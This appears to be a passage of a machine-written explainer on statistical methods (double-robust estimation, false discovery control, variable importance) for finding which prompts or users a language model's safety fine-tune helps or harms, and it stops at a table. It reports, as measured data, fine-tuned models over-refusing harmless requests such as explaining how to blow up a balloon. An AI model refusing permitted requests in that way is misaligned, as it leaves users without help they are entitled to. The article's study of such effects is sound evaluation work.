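# Testing which prompts and users a safety fine-tune helps or harms: double-robust methods and false discoveries

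## What it means for an attribute to change a fine-tune's effect

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It often also makes the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model on standard refusals, and it declined to explain either how to blow up a house or how to blow up a balloon. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) saw refusals of both kinds of prompt rise together during training.

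An average over all prompts can hide a fine-tune's losses on harmless requests. If its gains on harmful requests are larger, the fine-tune counts as an improvement even though it leaves some users worse off. Medical researchers face the same problem in clinical trials, where a drug that helps on average may do nothing for some patients and harm others. They first tried comparing subgroups of patients. *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2023) recounts that they struggled to choose the subgroups systematically and to allow for the number of comparisons. Statisticians have since built more formal tests. Many of these use double-robust estimation, which gives a correct answer if either of two fitted models is correct.

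No published study appears to have run such a test on a safety fine-tune, and applying these tests to language models is still only a proposal. Hines and colleagues demonstrate theirs on a clinical trial, and the most similar methods are also illustrated with medical examples.

### Two hundred prompts and five hundred attributes

Suppose an evaluator compares a model with its fine-tuned version on 200 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. A response is acceptable, and scores 1, if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. Otherwise it scores 0. For each prompt, the evaluator also records 500 yes/no attributes. An attribute is a property that the prompt or its user has before the model responds, such as the prompt being in Korean, the prompt mentioning medication, or the user being a nurse. "The response contains an apology" is not an attribute, because the fine-tune can change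 whether the model apologises. Prompts that share an attribute form a slice.

A study can have 500 attributes for only 200 prompts because software can generate attributes far faster than people can write and grade prompts. *From Tokens to Policy* (Cadei, Otchere and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to extract 9,216 candidate features from face images. Ordinary regression methods become unreliable when there are about as many candidate attributes as observations, or more.

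Each prompt has two potential outcomes. Write $Y(0)$ for the score that the original model's response would get and $Y(1)$ for the score of the fine-tuned model's response. The effect on that prompt is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which is 1 if the fine-tune repairs a bad response, −1 if it spoils a good one, and 0 if the score stays the same. The average effect is the mean of these differences over all prompts. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean among prompts with given attributes:

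$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt's whole list of 500 yes/no answers. There are $2^{500}$ possible lists, so most of the 200 prompts will have a list that no other prompt shares. The evaluator therefore cannot estimate the CATE by averaging over identical cases, and must use a model to estimate it from prompts with different lists. The effect in a single slice, such as all prompts that mention medication, is coarser because it is the CATE averaged over all prompts in the slice.

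In a clinical trial, each patient either gets the drug or does not, so the researcher sees only one of the patient's two potential outcomes. The same problem arises when a company sends each live user to one of two models. Many statistical methods exist to work around it, usually by computing a pseudo-outcome for each case, a number whose average, given the attributes, equals the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can avoid the problem by having both models answer every prompt, a design known as paired evaluation.

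In an invented example of the paired design, the fine-tune repairs 27 of 200 responses, spoils 25 and leaves the other 148 scores unchanged, for an average effect of +1 percentage point. Among the 40 prompts that mention medication, it repairs 3 responses and spoils 9, an effect of −15 points. Among the other 160, it repairs 24 and spoils 16, an effect of +5 points. The gap between the two groups is 20 points. Whether that gap is meaningful is a statistical question, but a conceptual question has to be settled first.

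### Predicting the outcome and modifying the effect

An effect modifier is an attribute with which the fine-tune's effect varies. Other attributes can help an evaluator predict how well a model will do, but not what the fine-tune changed.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, provide a real case. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the adversarial prompts that had most often drawn harmful answers from it. On test prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, harmful answers to harmful prompts fell from 3.2% to 0.3%, while refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. Restated as rates of acceptable responses, with any answer to a harmful prompt that the judges did not label harmful counting as acceptable, the four numbers are these:

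| Request | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96.8% | 99.7% | +2.9 points |
| Harmless | 95.5% | 68.0% | −27.5 points |

Down the column for the original model, harmfulness hardly predicts the outcome at all: the two rates are 1.3 points apart. Yet the effects differ by 30.4 points, so harmfulness is a strong modifier. (The harmful prompts in this test were also written as attacks and the harmless ones were not, so the contrast may owe something to style as well as to intent.)

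An attribute can also predict the outcome without changing the fine-tune's effect. Suppose the fine-tune raises the share of acceptable responses from 60% to 70% on long prompts and from 80% to 90% on short ones. Length predicts the outcome under both models, but the fine-tune adds 10 points either way. An evaluator who looked only at the fine-tuned model would see it fail three times as often on long prompts, and might blame the fine-tuning for a weakness the original model already had. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) avoid this mistake in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, their study of languages, by comparing each safety-trained model with a copy whose refusal behaviour they had removed. This keeps them from mistaking a model's weaker Korean for a harm of safety training.

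Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi (2026), in *Causal Stability Selection*, write the distinction into a formula. With $Z = 1$ for the fine-tuned model and $Z = 0$ for the original,

$$Y = \mu(X) + Z\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu(X)$ is the original model's expected score, $\tau(X)$ is the CATE and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Attributes that matter to $\mu$ are predictors, which medical writers call prognostic variables. Attributes that matter to $\tau$ are modifiers. Nothing stops an attribute from being both. Doctors face the same temptation to run the two together: in a review of steroid treatment for septic shock, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, warn that a patient at high risk of death is not necessarily a patient who responds better to the drug.

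An attribute can modify the effect even if the fine-tune harms no one, as when the effect is +2 points in one slice and +12 in another. Whether an attribute is a modifier also depends on the scale. In the example of long and short prompts, the fine-tune adds the same 10 points for both, but it cuts the failure rate by a quarter on long prompts (40% to 30%) and by half on short ones (20% to 10%). Prompt length therefore modifies the relative effect but not the absolute effect. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* uses "prognostic" for variables that leave a relative measure such as the hazard ratio unchanged, while Boileau, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Treatment Effect Modifier Discovery in High Dimensions*, define separate importance measures for absolute and relative effects. Because the CATE is a difference, "effect" here means a difference in percentage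 points unless the text says otherwise.

### From one p-value to five hundred

A test of the 20-point gap for prompts that mention medication starts from the null hypothesis that the fine-tune's effect does not depend on whether a prompt mentions medication. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold.

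To compute a p-value, the evaluator can keep each prompt's change in score fixed, randomly reassign the 40 "mentions medication" labels among the 200 prompts, and recompute the gap. Repeating this shuffle thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a gap of 20 points or more in either direction. With the invented numbers above, about 4% of shuffles do, so the p-value is about 0.04 and the gap is "significant" by the usual 5% convention. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies the same method to a single model's errors.

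A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Nor does a p-value of 0.04 mean there is a 4% chance that the gap is a fluke. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists both misreadings among the severe and widespread ones.

Another common mistake is to test each slice separately and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose the fine-tune had raised acceptable responses by exactly 10 points both in the slice of 40 and among the other 160, and the changes in each group had a typical standard deviation of 0.5. The p-value would be near 0.01 in the larger group and near 0.2 in the smaller one. The effect would be significant only in the larger group, even though it is the same size in both. The p-values differ only because the group sizes do, so the test has to be of the difference between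 the two effects.

Now let the evaluator do this for all 500 attributes. If none of them modifies the effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, and the expected number of false findings is

$$500 \times 0.05 = 25.$$

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) includes the same calculation for 60 tests, which gives an expected 3 false positives. Overlap between attributes doesn't change the expected count, but it makes the actual count more variable, because attributes that mark nearly the same prompts tend to produce false positives together. An evaluator who had found the medication gap by scanning 500 attributes would have very little reason to believe in it.

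One remedy is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false finding among all the tests. Without correction, that probability is practically 1 for 500 attributes if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction lowers it to at most 5% by dividing the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/500 = 0.0001. This strict cutoff suits settings where a single false finding would be serious, but it misses real modifiers whose p-values are small yet above 0.0001.

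The false discovery rate (FDR) is a less strict standard. It is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when the evaluator reports nothing. An FDR of 10% allows, on average, two false attributes in a list of twenty. When no attribute is a real modifier, the two standards coincide because every finding is false. The false share is then 1 if the evaluator reports anything and 0 otherwise, so an FDR of 10% means a 10% chance of reporting anything.

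The usual way to limit the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, picks a target $q$, and finds the largest rank $k$ at which the $k$-th p-value is no greater than $kq/m$. The attributes with the $k$ smallest p-values are the findings. With $m = 500$ and $q = 0.10$, the cutoff at rank $k$ is $0.0002k$, so the evaluator needs a p-value of at most 0.0002 to report a single finding, and ten p-values of at most 0.002 to report ten. An attribute can miss the cutoff at its own rank and still be a finding if a later p-value meets its cutoff. For example, if the three smallest p-values are 0.0003, 0.00035 and 0.0005, the first is above its cutoff of 0.0002, but all three attributes are findings because the third is below its cutoff of 0.0006.

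The medication gap has a p-value of 0.04, so it would pass only if at least 200 of the 500 attributes had p-values that low. To pass on its own, the gap between the 40 prompts and the rest would have to be about 34 points instead of 20.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies BH to 166 tests with a target of 5%, although the tests compare training methods and not attributes. Seventy-seven pass. The cutoff at that rank is 77 × 0.05/166, or 0.0232, and the largest p-value among the 77 is 0.0228. The target limits the expected share of false results among those 77 but does not identify which ones are false. BH's standard guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular technical sense, and it is not obvious whether tests on 500 overlapping attributes meet that condition.

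BH detects more real advantages than stricter corrections do, but the gain can be modest, and no correction can make up for too few prompts. In simulated evaluations with yes/no outcomes, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the probability of detecting the best option's advantage (the power) was 26% with BH and 21% with Bonferroni.

### Two meanings of "modifier" and four ways to look for one

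So far the example has considered attributes one at a time, which matches the marginal definition of an effect modifier. Under this definition, which Boileau and colleagues adopt, an attribute is an effect modifier if the fine-tune's effect varies with it, regardless of the other attributes. Under the conditional definition, which Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi adopt, an attribute is an effect modifier only if it helps predict the effect once the other attributes are known. The two definitions can identify quite different sets of attributes when attributes are correlated, as "mentions medication" and "the user is a nurse" presumably are.

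Researchers have taken four main approaches to the search. Hines and colleagues measure how much of the variation in the effect each attribute explains. Boileau and colleagues test each attribute separately, then correct for the number of tests. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi repeat the selection on many random subsamples of the data to limit errors in the final list. Repantis and colleagues, who work on AI evaluation and do not use double-robust estimation, fix the list of attributes in advance and confirm their findings on fresh examples.

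These approaches differ on whether an evaluator needs double robustness when both models answer every prompt, whether false discoveries stay under control when attributes outnumber prompts, and whether a statistically sound finding can still be wrong about the fine-tune.

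## How double-robust estimation works

When a company sends each live user to only one of the two models, it does not observe how the other model would have performed for that user. Statisticians developed double-robust estimation for data with missing outcomes like these.

In a hypothetical group of users who ask about medication, the fine-tuned model would respond acceptably to 80% and the original model to 50%, so the true effect is 30 percentage points. A coin flip determines which model each user gets.

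### Two ways to fill in the missing half

One way to estimate the effect is to predict the missing scores with an outcome model, which uses a user's attributes to estimate the expected score under the fine-tuned model and under the original. For users with attributes $x$, the true expected scores are $\mu_1(x)$ under the fine-tuned model and $\mu_0(x)$ under the original. A hat marks an estimate, so the estimated effect is $\hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x)$. Errors in the predictions can therefore bias the estimated effect. If the outcome model predicts 0.5 for the original model, and 0.6 instead of 0.8 for the fine-tuned model, the estimated effect is 10 points instead of 30. More data will not remove this error if the outcome model cannot represent the true relationship, for example because it omits an interaction between two attributes.

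The other way is to reweight the observed scores using the propensity score, $\pi(x)$, the probability that a user with attributes $x$ gets the fine-tuned model. If that probability is 20%, each such user who got the fine-tuned model represents five users with the same attributes, so the evaluator multiplies that user's score by 1/0.2, or 5. If the company assigns models by coin flip, it knows the propensity score is 0.5. If users pick their own model, the evaluator has to estimate the propensity score, and a wrong estimate also biases the answer.

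A double-robust estimate uses both models and is right if either model is right. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) quotes a textbook's summary of this advantage, that researchers get "two chances to get it right".

### The pseudo-outcome

Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, writes the pseudo-outcome for one user as

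$$\hat\varphi = \hat\mu_1(X) - \hat\mu_0(X) + \frac{Z - \hat\pi(X)}{\hat\pi(X)\{1-\hat\pi(X)\}}\,\{Y - \hat\mu_Z(X)\}$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the user met the fine-tuned model and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is the observed score. The difference $\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0$ is the effect that the outcome model predicts. The term in the last braces is the residual, meaning how far the user's actual score was from the prediction for the model that the user met. The fraction is a weight. It looks complicated but takes only two values: $1/\hat\pi$ for users of the fine-tuned model and $-1/(1-\hat\pi)$ for users of the original. With a coin flip these are +2 and −2.

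The formula is therefore a prediction plus a correction for the prediction's average error. As *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* explains, this works because the average score equals the average prediction plus the average residual. The evaluator sees residuals for only some users, so the formula weights those users to also represent the rest.

The table applies the formula to the medication slice in three cases. In the first, the outcome and propensity models are both correct. In the second, the outcome model predicts 0.6 for the fine-tuned model instead of 0.8. In the third, the outcome model is correct but the propensity score is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

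| Model the user met | Response | Share of users | Both right | Outcome model wrong | Propensity score wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Acceptable | 40% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned | Unacceptable | 10% | −1.30 | −1.10 | −0.70 |
| Original | Acceptable | 25% | −0.70 | −0.90 | −2.20 |
| Original | Unacceptable | 25% | 1.30 | 1.10 | 2.80 |
| **Average** | | | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

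All three averages equal the true effect. When the outcome model is wrong, it predicts an effect of only 0.10, but users of the fine-tuned model score 0.20 higher than it predicts, on average. Those users are half of the total and have a weight of 2, so the correction adds the missing 0.20. When only the propensity score is wrong, the wrong weights multiply residuals that average zero, so the correction averages zero. Weighting the raw scores with that propensity score, without an outcome model, would give an estimate of −75 points.

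A single user's pseudo-outcome is a poor estimate of the effect on that user. The true effect can only be −1, 0 or 1, but one pseudo-outcome in the table is 2.80. Pseudo-outcomes are useful when averaged over many users, and a wrong model makes those averages less precise even when they remain unbiased. The variance of the pseudo-outcome is 0.82 with both models right, 0.86 with the wrong outcome model and 3.25 with the wrong propensity score. With the wrong propensity score, the evaluator would need about four times as many users to get the same precision as with both models right.

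When a coin flip assigns the groups, the propensity score is already known, and the reason to fit an outcome model is also precision. Weighting the raw scores without an outcome model gives a variance of 2.51, about three times the 0.82 above. Within a single slice, subtracting one group's average score from the other's works just as well as using the pseudo-outcome. The outcome model improves on that subtraction when other attributes help predict who gets an acceptable response.

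### Why the bias is a product of two errors

Consider users with attributes $x$. A share $\pi$ of them meet the fine-tuned model, and their residuals average $\mu_1 - \hat\mu_1$. Each residual has weight $1/\hat\pi$, so the correction adds

$$\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}\,(\mu_1 - \hat\mu_1)$$

to the average over all these users. To repair the prediction fully, it should have added $\mu_1 - \hat\mu_1$. The shortfall or excess is the difference between the two, and the same reasoning applies to the original model. Together they give the bias that Kennedy derives, here slightly rearranged:

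$$\text{bias}(x) = \frac{\pi - \hat\pi}{\hat\pi}\,(\mu_1 - \hat\mu_1) + \frac{\pi - \hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}\,(\mu_0 - \hat\mu_0)$$

Each term in the bias is an error in the propensity score multiplied by an error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either error is zero. If both errors are small, their product is much smaller. For example, two errors of about 0.1 leave a bias on the order of 0.01.

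*Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* warns that when both models are wrong, a double-robust estimate can be more biased than one from a single model. In our example, both errors are large when the outcome model that predicts 0.6 is combined with the propensity score of 0.8. The bias is then −7.5 points and the estimated effect is 22.5 points, which is still closer to the truth than the 10 points from the outcome model alone. But if the wrong propensity score is 0.2 instead, the bias is +30 points and the estimate is 60 points, further from the truth than the outcome model's.

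### Being right eventually and having a valid interval

Double robustness in its classic sense guarantees only that an estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the truth as the sample grows. A valid test also needs the bias to shrink faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of users. Otherwise, confidence intervals stay off-centre by an amount comparable to their width, and p-values are wrong too.

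Because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, it can shrink fast enough even when each error shrinks more slowly. Suppose each error is about $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 users, each error is about 0.1 and their product is about 0.01, the same size as $1/\sqrt{n}$. So both errors need to shrink only a little faster than $n^{-1/4}$, or one model can be accurate enough to make up for the other. Hines and colleagues call this property "rate double robust". If an evaluator used the outcome model alone, its error would generally need to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which flexible machine-learning methods do not normally achieve.

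When one model is right and the other is wrong, only one of the two senses of double robustness holds. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, explains that the estimate still converges, but with flexible methods it generally does so only as fast as the good model improves, so the usual confidence interval no longer applies. Randomising by coin flip avoids this problem because the propensity score is known. Its error is exactly zero at any sample size, and so is the product of the two models' errors. Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, point out that estimates from a balanced trial remain consistent even if the outcome model is wrong. This is a strong reason for a company comparing two language models to randomise.

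Without randomisation, $n^{-1/4}$ can be hard to reach. At that rate, halving a model's error takes 16 times as much data. Kennedy's review gives the example of a fairly smooth function (roughly, one with five derivatives) of 50 attributes, for which the best possible rate is $n^{-1/12}$. Halving the error then takes 4,096 times as much data. If only a few attributes matter, the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, can reach the required rate. The number of attributes that matter has to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/\log d$, where $d$ is the total number of attributes. With 200 users and 500 attributes, that ratio is about 2.3. This suggests that very few attributes can matter, although 2.3 is not a precise limit because the condition describes what happens as samples grow.

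Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) caution in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that the theoretical guarantees often do not cover machine-learning software with its default settings.

### Cross-fitting

The correction works only if the residuals reflect the outcome model's mistakes. A flexible model can memorise its training data, and its residuals on that data then understate its mistakes. In the extreme case, it reproduces every observed score exactly, so every residual is zero and the pseudo-outcome equals the outcome model's own prediction.

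Cross-fitting prevents this by never computing a user's residual with a model that has seen that user. With 200 users and five groups of 40, the evaluator

1. fits the outcome model and, if necessary, the propensity score on 160 users;
2. uses them to compute pseudo-outcomes for the other 40;
3. repeats this until every group has had its turn.

Statisticians have split samples for this purpose for nearly half a century, according to Kennedy's review. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined cross-fitting with formulas that, like the pseudo-outcome, are insensitive to small errors in the fitted models. This combination is called double or debiased machine learning.

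Ahrens and colleagues measured how much the double-robust formula and cross-fitting each contribute. They simulated 10,000 datasets based on a study of how eligibility for an American retirement plan affects household savings, and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average effect. With both the formula and cross-fitting, 94.5% of intervals did. Without cross-fitting, 91.1% did. Coverage was 83.4% with outcome models alone and 85.1% with weighting alone, even though both used cross-fitting and intervals based on the estimates' true spread, which a real analyst would not know. The formula therefore mattered more than cross-fitting in this simulation. In another of their simulations, which concerned a different kind of estimate, boosted trees without cross-fitting produced intervals that never contained the true value.

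The random division into groups adds some noise. When Ahrens and colleagues estimated the effect of a hospital stay on medical spending with five different divisions, one estimate ranged from 3,204 to 3,486, a spread of roughly 30% of its standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure with several divisions and reporting the median. With a few hundred users, an evaluator who used only one division could easily report an attribute that they would not have reported with another.

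### From pseudo-outcomes to attributes

The pseudo-outcome averages to the CATE among users with the same attributes, so the evaluator can regress it on those attributes like any other outcome. This method is called the DR-learner ("DR" stands for doubly robust). The regression's prediction for a user estimates the CATE, and the average pseudo-outcome in a slice estimates the effect in that slice. Hines and colleagues' importance measures use the same pseudo-outcomes.

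Kennedy compares the DR-learner with an ideal regression that has both scores for every user. Apart from constant factors, the DR-learner's mean squared error exceeds the ideal regression's by at most the product of the mean squared errors of the propensity and outcome models. This bound holds for almost any regression method in the final step. Kennedy's version fits the two models on separate parts of the data to keep their errors independent.

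The obvious alternative, called the T-learner, is to fit one outcome model to the fine-tuned model's users and another to the original model's users, then take the difference between their predictions. *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) describes the DR-learner as the T-learner with weighted residuals added. Hines and colleagues identify two problems with the T-learner. An analyst can control how smooth each outcome model is but not how smooth their difference is, so the difference may be erratic. Each outcome model is also tuned to the users it was fitted on, who may differ from the population the analyst cares about.

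Kennedy built an example in which both faults appear. The treatment has no effect on anyone, but the expected outcome is a jagged function of a single attribute. The chance of treatment is 90% for people with positive values of the attribute and 10% for people with negative values. Each outcome model is therefore detailed where it has plenty of data and too smooth where it has little. Subtracting one model from the other produces bumps that look like variation in the effect. Over 500 simulations, the double-robust estimates had a squared bias about 100 times smaller than the estimates from subtraction.

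Those bumps can produce false discoveries in a search for effect modifiers. An attribute that only predicts the score can appear to change the fine-tune's effect because the two outcome models captured it unequally well. The DR-learner reduces that risk because its final regression models the effect directly and can estimate a constant effect.

Another of Kennedy's simulations matches the evaluator's situation, with 500 attributes and 200 observations. The true effect was again zero, and 50 of the attributes influenced both the outcome and the chance of treatment. The DR-learner came closer to the ideal regression than subtraction did, and its advantage seemed to grow with the sample size. But its errors were larger than in the example with one attribute, and at 200 observations both methods gave rough estimates.

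### Problems that double robustness does not solve

Both fitted models use only recorded attributes. Suppose that a fine-tune changes nothing, and that experienced users get acceptable responses 90% of the time from either the original or the fine-tuned model, while novices get them 50% of the time. Experience is not recorded. If users choose their own model, and 80% of those who choose the fine-tuned one are experienced but only 20% of those who choose the original are, the acceptance rate will be 82% for the fine-tuned model and 58% for the original. An evaluator who fits the recorded data perfectly will still report an effect of 24 points. This problem is called unmeasured confounding, in which something outside the data affects both which model a user gets and how good the response is. Random assignment rules it out. Without random assignment, as Boileau and colleagues observe, the assumption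 of no unmeasured confounding becomes more plausible as the analyst includes more attributes that precede treatment.

Including more attributes can push some propensity scores closer to 0 or 1. This is a problem because every method here assumes positivity, meaning that users with any given attributes have some real chance of meeting either model. The pseudo-outcome divides by that chance. If only 1% of users in the medication slice meet the fine-tuned model, each of them has a weight of 100, and a single unacceptable response produces a pseudo-outcome of −79.7. The variance is then about 20 times what it would be if a coin flip assigned users to models. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

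This problem has already arisen in language-model evaluation. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ranked five language-model configurations by average quality on 4,961 prompts, without looking for effect modifiers. They reused one configuration's stored responses to judge the others, so each weight depended on how probable a whole response was under two configurations, and those probabilities often differ greatly. A double-robust method, which they had expected to perform best, ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for a direct method that scored newly generated responses and 38% for weighting alone. The top two methods did almost equally well, so the correction brought no benefit, and Landesberg and Narayan conclude that it added noise. A company that assigns users by coin flip would not have this problem, because its weights are always 2.

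Under the right conditions, double robustness makes each p-value trustworthy by itself, but an evaluator who tests 500 attributes still has to correct for the number of tests. Sechidis and colleagues, who apply the DR-learner to five trials of a drug for psoriatic arthritis, list multiple testing among the field's main difficulties because searching through many subgroups turns up findings that later studies cannot replicate.

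## First view: measure how much of the variation each attribute explains

Hines and colleagues measure how much of the fine-tune's unevenness each attribute accounts for. They start from the variance of the CATE, which reflects how widely the average effect differs between cases with different attributes. An attribute's importance is the amount by which this variance falls when the analyst leaves the attribute out. A p-value doesn't measure this, since the gap on medication prompts could have a p-value of 0.04 whether medication accounts for most of the unevenness or only a little of it.

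In the invented example, 20% of prompts mention medication, and the effect on them is 20 points lower than on the rest. If medication were the only recorded attribute, the CATE would be −15 points for prompts that mention it and +5 for the others, and its variance would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 20² = 64 square points. The standard deviation, 8 points, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the average effect of +1 point.

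One argument for this approach is that it takes the size of a difference into account. Given enough users, even a half-point gap between a 20% slice and the rest is statistically significant, but it produces a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, which the evaluator can safely ignore. The measure also assumes no model form. A regression coefficient has a clear meaning only if the regression is roughly right, and critics of the importance scores built into random forests found that they favour continuous attributes and those with many categories. The variance of the true CATE doesn't depend on whether the analyst estimates it with a lasso, a forest or a neural network, or on how the analyst codes an attribute, such as using the logarithm of prompt length.

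The number has a practical meaning too, as Sánchez-Becerra (2023), in *Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning*, proves. Suppose a company could send each prompt to whichever model does better on prompts with those attributes. Compared with using the better model for everything, the gain is at most half the standard deviation of the CATE, or 4 points in the example. Taking the average effect into account tightens the limit to

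$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-|1| + \sqrt{64 + 1^2}\right) \approx 3.5 \text{ points.}$$

The actual gain would be 3 points, because sending medication prompts to the original model avoids a 15-point loss on a fifth of all prompts. An evaluator who finds a very small variance can drop routing without designing a router.

Because this score is based on a variance, it doesn't show whether the fine-tune helps or harms a slice. If an attribute splits the prompts in half, it gets the same score whether the two effects are +2 and +12 or −5 and +5, although only the second pair includes a harmed slice. Hines and colleagues warn that an attribute can matter a great deal to the size of an effect and not at all to its sign. Ziersen and Martinussen (2024), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects with survival outcome*, offer a signed companion measure. For a yes/no attribute, it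 is a weighted average of the difference in effect between cases with and without the attribute that are otherwise alike. It can miss an attribute that raises the effect in some cases and lowers it in others, since the differences may cancel, so an evaluator looking for harmed users would want both measures.

### From the definition to an estimate

Write $\tau_{-j}(x)$ for the CATE given every attribute except attribute $j$. The importance of $j$ is

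$$\Theta_j = \mathrm{var}\{\tau(X)\} - \mathrm{var}\{\tau_{-j}(X)\} = E\big[\{\tau(X) - \tau_{-j}(X)\}^2\big].$$

The right-hand form is the average squared change in the predicted effect when the analyst stops using the attribute, so importance is never negative. Dividing $\Theta_j$ by the total variance of the CATE gives a share between 0 and 1. This share is like the $R^2$ of a regression, but for variation in the effect rather than in the score.

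If the evaluator knew each user's true effect, $Y(1) - Y(0)$, estimation would be simple. Predict that effect with all the attributes, predict it again without attribute $j$, and see how much the mean squared error rises. Some of the error comes from differences between users with identical attributes, but that part is the same in both predictions and cancels. When each user meets only one model, the pseudo-outcome $\hat\varphi$ can stand in for the unseen effect:

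$$\hat\Theta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\{\hat\varphi_i - \hat\tau_{-j}(x_i)\}^2 - \{\hat\varphi_i - \hat\tau(x_i)\}^2\Big].$$

To get $\hat\tau_{-j}$, Hines and colleagues compute the pseudo-outcomes once, with every attribute, and leave out attribute $j$ only in the last regression. Repeating the whole analysis without the attribute would be a mistake. If users choose their own model, and nurses tend to choose the fine-tuned one, then deleting "the user is a nurse" also deletes the adjustment for that preference.

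Their cross-fitting is more elaborate than the version for pseudo-outcomes alone, because the CATE model learns from pseudo-outcomes that are themselves estimates. With 200 users in five groups of 40, the evaluator

1. takes each pair of groups in turn, fits the outcome and propensity models on the other 120 users, and computes pseudo-outcomes for the 80 users in the pair;
2. for each group, regresses the pseudo-outcomes of the other 160 users on all the attributes, using only pseudo-outcomes from models that never saw the group, and predicts the CATE for its 40 users;
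3. averages the four pseudo-outcomes that each user now has;
4. for each group, regresses the estimated CATE of the other 160 users on every attribute except $j$, and predicts again for its 40 users;
5. puts the results into the formula for $\hat\Theta_j$, and repeats step 4 for the next attribute.

There are ten pairs of groups, so step 1 takes ten rounds of fitting. Step 4 takes five regressions for each attribute, or 2,500 for 500 attributes.

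The estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the propensity and outcome models meet the usual double-robust condition and the errors in both CATE regressions shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Assigning treatment by coin flip satisfies the first condition but does not help with the second. An estimate can also be negative, which happens when the predictions improve without the attribute. Ziersen and Martinussen note that estimated shares can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and suggest a transformation that keeps them inside. They also extend the method to outcomes such as time until death, and find that the formula has the same form given a suitable pseudo-outcome.

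An HIV trial analysed by Hines and colleagues shows how much cross-fitting matters. They compared two treatments in 1,083 patients with 12 recorded attributes. The outcome was the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the treatments differed by about 28 cells per cubic millimetre on average. Cross-fitting lowered the estimated standard deviation of the CATE from 60 cells to 35 and raised the p-value for the variance from below 0.01 to 0.18. An analyst who skipped it would have reported large differences between patients that could not be distinguished from chance in the cross-fitted analysis. In their simulations too, estimates tended to be too high without sample splitting and too low with it. Underestimating is the safer error for someone worried about false discoveries.

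They recommend estimating the total variance of the CATE first and examining single attributes only if large variation remains plausible. An evaluator has good reason to follow that order. One trial had five times as many patients as the example has prompts, and one-fortieth as many attributes, and still could not establish that the effect varied at all.

### Leave one out, keep one in, or average over every combination

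The definition above leaves one attribute out and keeps all the others. An analyst can also keep one attribute and drop all the others. Importance is then the variance in the effect that the attribute explains alone. The 64 square points for medication are an example. Keep-one-in importance matches the marginal definition of an effect modifier, and leave-one-out importance matches the conditional definition.

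Shapley values are a compromise, borrowed from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among cooperating players. An attribute's Shapley value is the amount of explained variance it adds when attributes are included one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

Hines and colleagues compare the three in a simulated example with six attributes, where the true effect is $X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3$. Each attribute has a variance of 1, and the attributes are correlated in pairs ($X_1$ with $X_2$, $X_3$ with $X_4$, $X_5$ with $X_6$), with a correlation of 0.5 in each pair. The variance of the effect is 8.

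| Attribute | Weight in the true effect | Leave-one-out | Keep-one-in | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 2.375 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 3 | 6.25 | 4.625 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4.5** | **11.5** | **8** |

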